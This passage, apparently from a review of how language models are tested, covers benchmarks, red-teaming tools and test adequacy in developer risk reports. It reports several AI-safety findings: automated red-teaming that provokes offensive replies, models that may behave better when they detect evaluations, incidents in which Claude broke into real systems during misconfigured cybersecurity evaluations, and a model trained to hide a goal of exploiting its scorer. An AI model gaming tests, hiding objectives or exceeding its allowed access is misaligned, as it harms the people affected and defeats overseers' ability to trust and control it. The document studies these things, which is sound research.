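Here N_g is the number of inputs in group g, N is the total across all groups, n_g is the number labelled in group g and s_g is the number of failures among those labelled. Weighting the groups this way removes the bias, but the estimate still depends on which inputs happen to be labelled. In the second row, the tester labels only 20 confident inputs to represent 90,000. If none fails, the estimate is about 4%, and if one fails, it is about 8.5%. The third row uses Neyman allocation, which gives more labels to groups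 that are large or have mixed results. It is the best split for estimating the failure rate, but it finds fewer than half as many failures as the split in the second row.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, found the same conflict in 17 language models fine-tuned to classify code. They left out models that write code because the usual confidence scores do not apply directly to a sequence of tokens. The results below are for detecting security vulnerabilities with a budget of 200 programs. Every method except random selection used DeepGini scores.

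| Method | Failures found | Typical error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 77 | 3.4 points |
| DeepEST, an adaptive search for failures | 95 | 8.4 points |
| KCenterHT, which samples from groups with similar scores | 77 | 3.2 points |
| Random selection weighted towards high scores | 82 | 3.1 points |

DeepEST found 23% more failures than random selection but more than doubled the error in the accuracy estimate, even after a correction for its uneven sampling. Weighted selection seems to find slightly more failures than random selection with slightly less error, but it can draw the same program twice, so some of its 82 failures may be repeats. None of these methods is much better than random selection for estimating accuracy in this task.

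Active testing methods choose which answers to label in order to estimate a model's performance. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a smaller model to guide the choice, and found that this worked well even before the large model had answered anything. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to generated text. On several benchmarks, its method came close to the ideal allocation, which testers could calculate only if they already knew the results.

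### A hundred questions instead of 14,000

Researchers who build benchmarks have the same wish to save money, but they usually have something that software testers lack: the answers of hundreds of earlier models to the same questions. Polo and colleagues used these with item response theory, a statistical method from school and university testing. It estimates the chance that model l answers question i correctly as

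$$p_{il}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i\theta_l+\beta_i)}$$

where θ is the model's ability, β is related to the question's difficulty and α sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If α and β are both 1, a model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of answering correctly and a model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance. Polo and colleagues gave each model several abilities instead of one, because a model may be good at law and bad at algebra.

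Their method works in five steps:

1. Collect the past results of about 300 models on every question.
2. Use them to estimate α and β for each question.
3. Sort the questions into 100 clusters with similar values and keep one typical question from each.
4. Run the new model on those 100 questions, and weight each result by the size of its cluster.
5. Estimate the model's ability, predict its results on the questions it skipped, and combine this prediction with the weighted score.

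On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, 100 questions were enough to estimate the scores of newly released models with an average error of 1.9 percentage points. Among 99 randomly chosen models, the error was above 4 points for only one. Cutting the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks, from 29,000 questions to 600 gave an average error of about 2%.

Much of this saving is possible because estimating an average score doesn't take 14,000 questions. If a model gets 60% of questions right, a plain random sample of about 380 would also give an average error of 2 points. Item response theory therefore cuts the number by a further factor of about four, which is useful but much smaller than the full 140-fold reduction from 14,000 to 100. An error of 2 points is also too large for ranking models whose scores differ by one point.

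The method assumes that the same questions are hard for new models as for old ones. Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a model that fails easy questions but answers difficult ones, and they recommend updating the selection regularly. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks and concluded that no reduction is safe for every benchmark. They note that random sampling can do as well as more elaborate methods when new models differ greatly from old ones.

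### Choosing questions during the test

A fixed set of 100 questions wastes some of them on any given model, because a strong model will answer the easy ones correctly and a weak model will fail the hard ones. Adaptive tests choose each question in light of the answers so far. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) describes a typical procedure. Every model gets the same ten questions, the program estimates its ability, and it then picks the remaining question with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would narrow the estimate. With a single ability, this is

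$$I_i(\theta)=\alpha_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

Among questions with the same α, the most informative are those the model has an even chance of answering correctly. Such a question gives about five times as much information as one the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly.

The program can also end the test once it can tell the models apart with a chosen level of confidence. The method described in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) does this, and it needed 32% fewer questions and cost 39% less than an adaptive test of fixed length. The savings depend on the models, however. Ling and colleagues point out that telling two close competitors apart may require almost the whole benchmark. Adaptive tests also have to wait for each answer or batch of answers before choosing more questions. They give different models different questions, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

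Neither a fixed short test nor an adaptive one is well suited to finding rare failures. If a model gives a disastrous answer to 14 of 14,000 questions, a random set of 100 questions has about a 10% chance of including any of the 14. The estimated average could still be accurate, because 14 answers hardly affect it. A tester worried about such answers should keep the full set of questions and use a ranking to decide which to check first.

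## How much of this reached benchmarks and red-teaming?

Most of the fuzzers, metamorphic relations and coverage criteria described so far come from software engineering researchers. The companies that build the strongest language models test them mainly with benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring) and red-teaming. Benchmarks and red-teaming include some software-testing methods, often under other names, but hardly any measures of test adequacy.

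### Why these two practices became standard

A company that releases a general-purpose model can't list everything its customers will ask, so it has no full specification to test against. A benchmark avoids this problem by fixing a set of tasks in advance. Unlike neuron coverage, a benchmark works when the weights are secret, because it needs only the model's answers, and produces scores that people can compare between models.

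In 2022 even benchmark scores were hard to compare, because each developer chose its own tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found that developers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks. It raised the figure to 96.0% by running 30 models under the same conditions.

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) also borrowed from software testing, whether deliberately or not. It listed the kinds of task, subject and language that an evaluation might include, then chose some and named important omissions, such as neglected dialects of English. This applies the idea of test coverage to the meaning of inputs. To measure robustness, it altered inputs, for instance by adding typing errors, and took the model's worst result across the versions of each input. Because the inputs had labels, this also caught a model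 that gave the same wrong answer every time, which a metamorphic test would miss.

Benchmarks were less useful against deliberate misuse, since attackers don't choose their questions from a published list. Developers therefore asked people to attack their models. OpenAI, for example, recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to probe GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023.

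Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had already automated part of this work in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They used one language model to write 500,000 questions for a DeepMind chatbot and a classifier to find offensive replies. The classifier flagged about 18,000 replies, or 3.7%. One of their improvements was to put earlier questions into the prompt as examples, favouring those that had provoked offensive replies, much as a fuzzer reuses seeds. Another was to train the question-writing model by rewarding it for provoking such replies, which raised the rate above 40%. But 78% of the questions in that run contained the word "invisible", mostly asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The repetition was clear because the team had measured the variety of the questions as well as the success rate.

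By 2024 researchers had many automatic attacks but no common way to count successes. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provided 510 harmful requests and a standard judge. It set some of the requests aside for developing attacks, so researchers didn't need to tune attacks on the ones used for the final score. *HarmBench* also found that changing the maximum length of a model's answer shifted attack success rates by up to 30%. With the length fixed, it compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences, and found no attack that worked against all of them and no defence that stopped every attack.

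### What the tools check

In *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models*, Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024) compared everyday practice with a list of topics from research on testing machine learning. They first looked at OpenCompass, a popular collection of 76 benchmarks. Of these, 74 tested correctness, one fairness and one robustness. None was dedicated to privacy, security, efficiency or interpretability.

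"Correctness" is a broad label here that covers mathematics, summarising and writing code. OpenCompass also concentrates on general ability, and Hudson and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks for the missing topics exist elsewhere. The count is therefore good evidence of what an OpenCompass user would measure, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

A March 2024 review of the documentation for five widely used open-source testing tools found that all five offered test oracles, ranging from simple text matching to judge models. This emphasis makes sense because a tester has to check a customer-service model's replies for both accuracy and politeness. None of the tools ranked tests, skipped redundant ones, or helped testers decide whether their tests were adequate. The sample is small, with all five tools found through a single search, and the results are almost three years old.

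Toolmakers have since adopted fuzzing more readily than the other methods. PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, includes a fuzzer modelled on GPTFuzzer. Nvidia's scanner garak sends a model many prepared attacks and can first use "buffs" to paraphrase, translate or encode them.

Buffs resemble the transformations in metamorphic testing, but garak evaluates each answer separately, without comparing it to the answer to the original prompt. This avoids false alarms when an alteration changes the prompt's meaning, but it also means that inconsistency alone never counts as a failure. Giskard, an open-source testing library, has offered explicit metamorphic tests, such as checking whether a classifier's prediction stays the same when typing errors are added to the input.

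Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, can repeat each question a set number of times and count it as passed only if enough of the answers are right. The user still chooses the questions.

Coverage in red-teaming tools is usually measured against a checklist of risks. Promptfoo, for example, can organise its attacks under published lists, including one for language-model applications from the security group OWASP. A tester who completes the checklist still can't tell from it whether ten prompts about data leaks were enough.

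### Four related questions, all of which must be right

An ordinary benchmark score is an average over single answers, so a model that occasionally fails easy questions can still score very well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to expose those failures. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

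The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording, objects or layout. This closely resembles metamorphic testing, but, as in HELM, someone has to supply a correct answer for every prompt.

Kelly and colleagues compare two ways of scoring repeated attempts. One, written pass@k, gives credit if any of k attempts is right, which is how jailbreak fuzzers count harmful answers. The other, written pass^k, gives credit only if all of them are. If a model answers correctly with probability p, independently each time, the stricter score is

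$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.97, the chance that all four attempts succeed is 89%, while pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, is almost exactly 100%. A developer who wants every answer to be safe or correct needs the stricter score.

Of 18 models, the best five were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. All five reached 100% under lenient scoring, which counted their best attempts within each family. Under strict scoring, which required them to be right across both repeats and variations, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the highest. The gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models.

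Requiring several right answers in a row lowers a score even if the model is not unusually erratic, as the example above shows, so some of the fall from 97% to 86% is arithmetic. The strict score is still more useful to someone planning to let a model work unsupervised, because one error in a chain of steps may spoil the result.

However, that person can't use the exam to estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that people find it easy and that a failure look absurd. The exam therefore excludes questions that all five models answered correctly every time, as well as failures too dull for anyone to share.

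The exam's categories came from mistakes that people had posted on social media. The team expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and grouped the prompts into 23 abilities, 20 of which appear in the final exam. Causal and counterfactual reasoning has only two families of prompts, or eight prompts, while following awkward constraints has 13 families, so saying that the exam covers 20 abilities would hide how unevenly it tests them. Visual perception accounts for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

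Few leading benchmarks test models on repeated runs or variations of a question, and Kelly and colleagues knew of none that did both across basic text and image tasks. Software testers had been writing invariance tests for language models since CheckList, so the idea took several years to appear in benchmarks in this form.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the best-known benchmark of programming ability, had the test oracle problem even though its oracle was ordinary code. The model receives a real software project and a description of a bug or missing feature, and changes the program to address it. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote alongside their solution.

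Those tests fit one solution and may reject another that works just as well. For example, a test may call a function by a name that the description never gave. OpenAI knew of this risk and had hired software developers in 2024 to screen the original benchmark. The 500 problems that passed became the "Verified" version.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its models often failed them. It found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular implementation, and in another 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 problems, since models failed those less often, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. The best models then scored around 80%, so much of the remaining room for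 improvement was in problems with faulty oracles.

OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions. A model that has memorized the developers' solution can supply the function name that the problem leaves out, pass the unfair test and score higher than a model that is better at programming but was not trained on the solution. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark to measure its leading models and advised other developers to do the same.

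Software engineers have long known that tests can be wrong, and they have long dealt with this by reading the failures to check whether they are real. People did the same for benchmarks, but the failures on SWE-bench Verified did not get a thorough check until about eighteen months after its release. By then, developers had been comparing models on differences of one or two points.

### Arguing that the testing was enough

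When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that reports benchmark scores, red-teaming results and other checks. Most of the card describes what the developer tested. Test adequacy concerns a separate question, whether those tests justify the release.

Counting successes can't settle it for rare disasters. Suppose a developer runs n independent tests, drawn in the same way as real use, and sees no failure. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

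$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.03%. In a service that answers a million requests a day, that would mean 300 failures a day. The tests are also never a random sample of future use, and a model may behave differently once its users or tools change.

Anthropic therefore bases its case about misalignment (behaviour or goals that conflict with what the developer intended) on eight claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the damage if it did go unnoticed.

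The seventh claim, that the "threat modeling is sufficient", is the closest the report comes to a statement of test adequacy. Threat modelling means listing the ways something could go wrong, so the claim is that the list is complete enough. That depends on the judgement of the people who drew up the list, and no percentage of items tested could support it, as in the earlier invented grid of risks and attack styles.

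Software testers would recognise two of the limitations Anthropic lists. Some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than the company expects, which is the usual worry about untested inputs. Abilities may also change suddenly as models grow, so evidence from one version might not carry over to the next.

Another limitation, which has no close parallel in image classifiers, is that language models may detect evaluations more often than the company testing them believes. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, adding more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem, however varied they look to the tester. An adequate test set would then have to resemble real use so closely that the model can't tell the difference.

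### What outside reviewers made of it

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these arguments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

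They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A test that finds no fault is reassuring only if it has been shown to detect that fault when it is present. If limited ability is the main reason for thinking a model safe, that reason will weaken as models improve, even if the testing stays just as good.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than someone reading only that version would suppose.

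Earlier and later reviews follow much the same pattern. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from real use is very valuable, but it is available only after release and provides little information about harms that are rare or slow to appear.

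Anthropic also argued in its February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed this part in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. After the August report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

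For that last review, METR had extensive access to private information, but readers can check little of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

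These reviews are a partial exception to the complaint that evaluators ignore adequacy. METR repeatedly judged the evidence separately from the conclusion, and was willing to say that a conclusion was probably right but the evidence for it was insufficient. It made these judgments by reading an argument and looking for gaps, so another careful reader might disagree about how much evidence is enough, and neither would have a measurement to settle the disagreement.

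### Neglected, or out of reach?

Hudson and colleagues want the testing of language models to be organised around software engineering's list of topics, including adequacy, by 2030. Adequacy matters because, without some account of where testers looked, a reader who learns that they found nothing serious can't tell whether the model is safe or the search was poor.

Anthropic met this difficulty when it searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left some evaluations connected to the internet when they should have been cut off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The AI agent used to find the relevant material missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access.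 Staff came across that set in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

Anthropic then ran a second, much broader search. A program scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Recovering the four known cases is a useful check on the search, and the first search had no such check. But with only four cases, a search that found half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen (0.5⁴). The four also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they may have shared features that made them all easy to recognise. An incident whose transcript showed no sign of internet access would never have reached the second stage.

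Evaluators can fairly reply that nobody has given them a coverage measure worth adopting. Neither neuron coverage nor RACC, the measure based on safety concepts, has proved a reliable sign of faults. A developer that reported either number would make its results more precise but provide little extra assurance, and might start choosing tests to raise the number.

They can also point out that experts don't search at random. A biologist knows which missing step keeps a novice from making a pathogen, and can spend a week on that step. Those prompts would score low on a coverage measure because they would all fall in one cell of the grid. But when a single confirmed failure is enough to delay a release, searching the right area thoroughly is more useful than spreading prompts evenly across the grid.

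That is a strong argument for using experts to find failures, but a much weaker one for claiming that few failures remain, because experts also overlook failures and their reports seldom let a reader estimate how many. The testing researchers are right on that narrower point, although their own measures don't yet provide that estimate either.

Researchers can test how well people find faults by planting one in a model, which requires no coverage measure. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams, who knew only that something was wrong with the model, to find out what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model text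 and read its replies, as most outside testers of commercial models do, did not.
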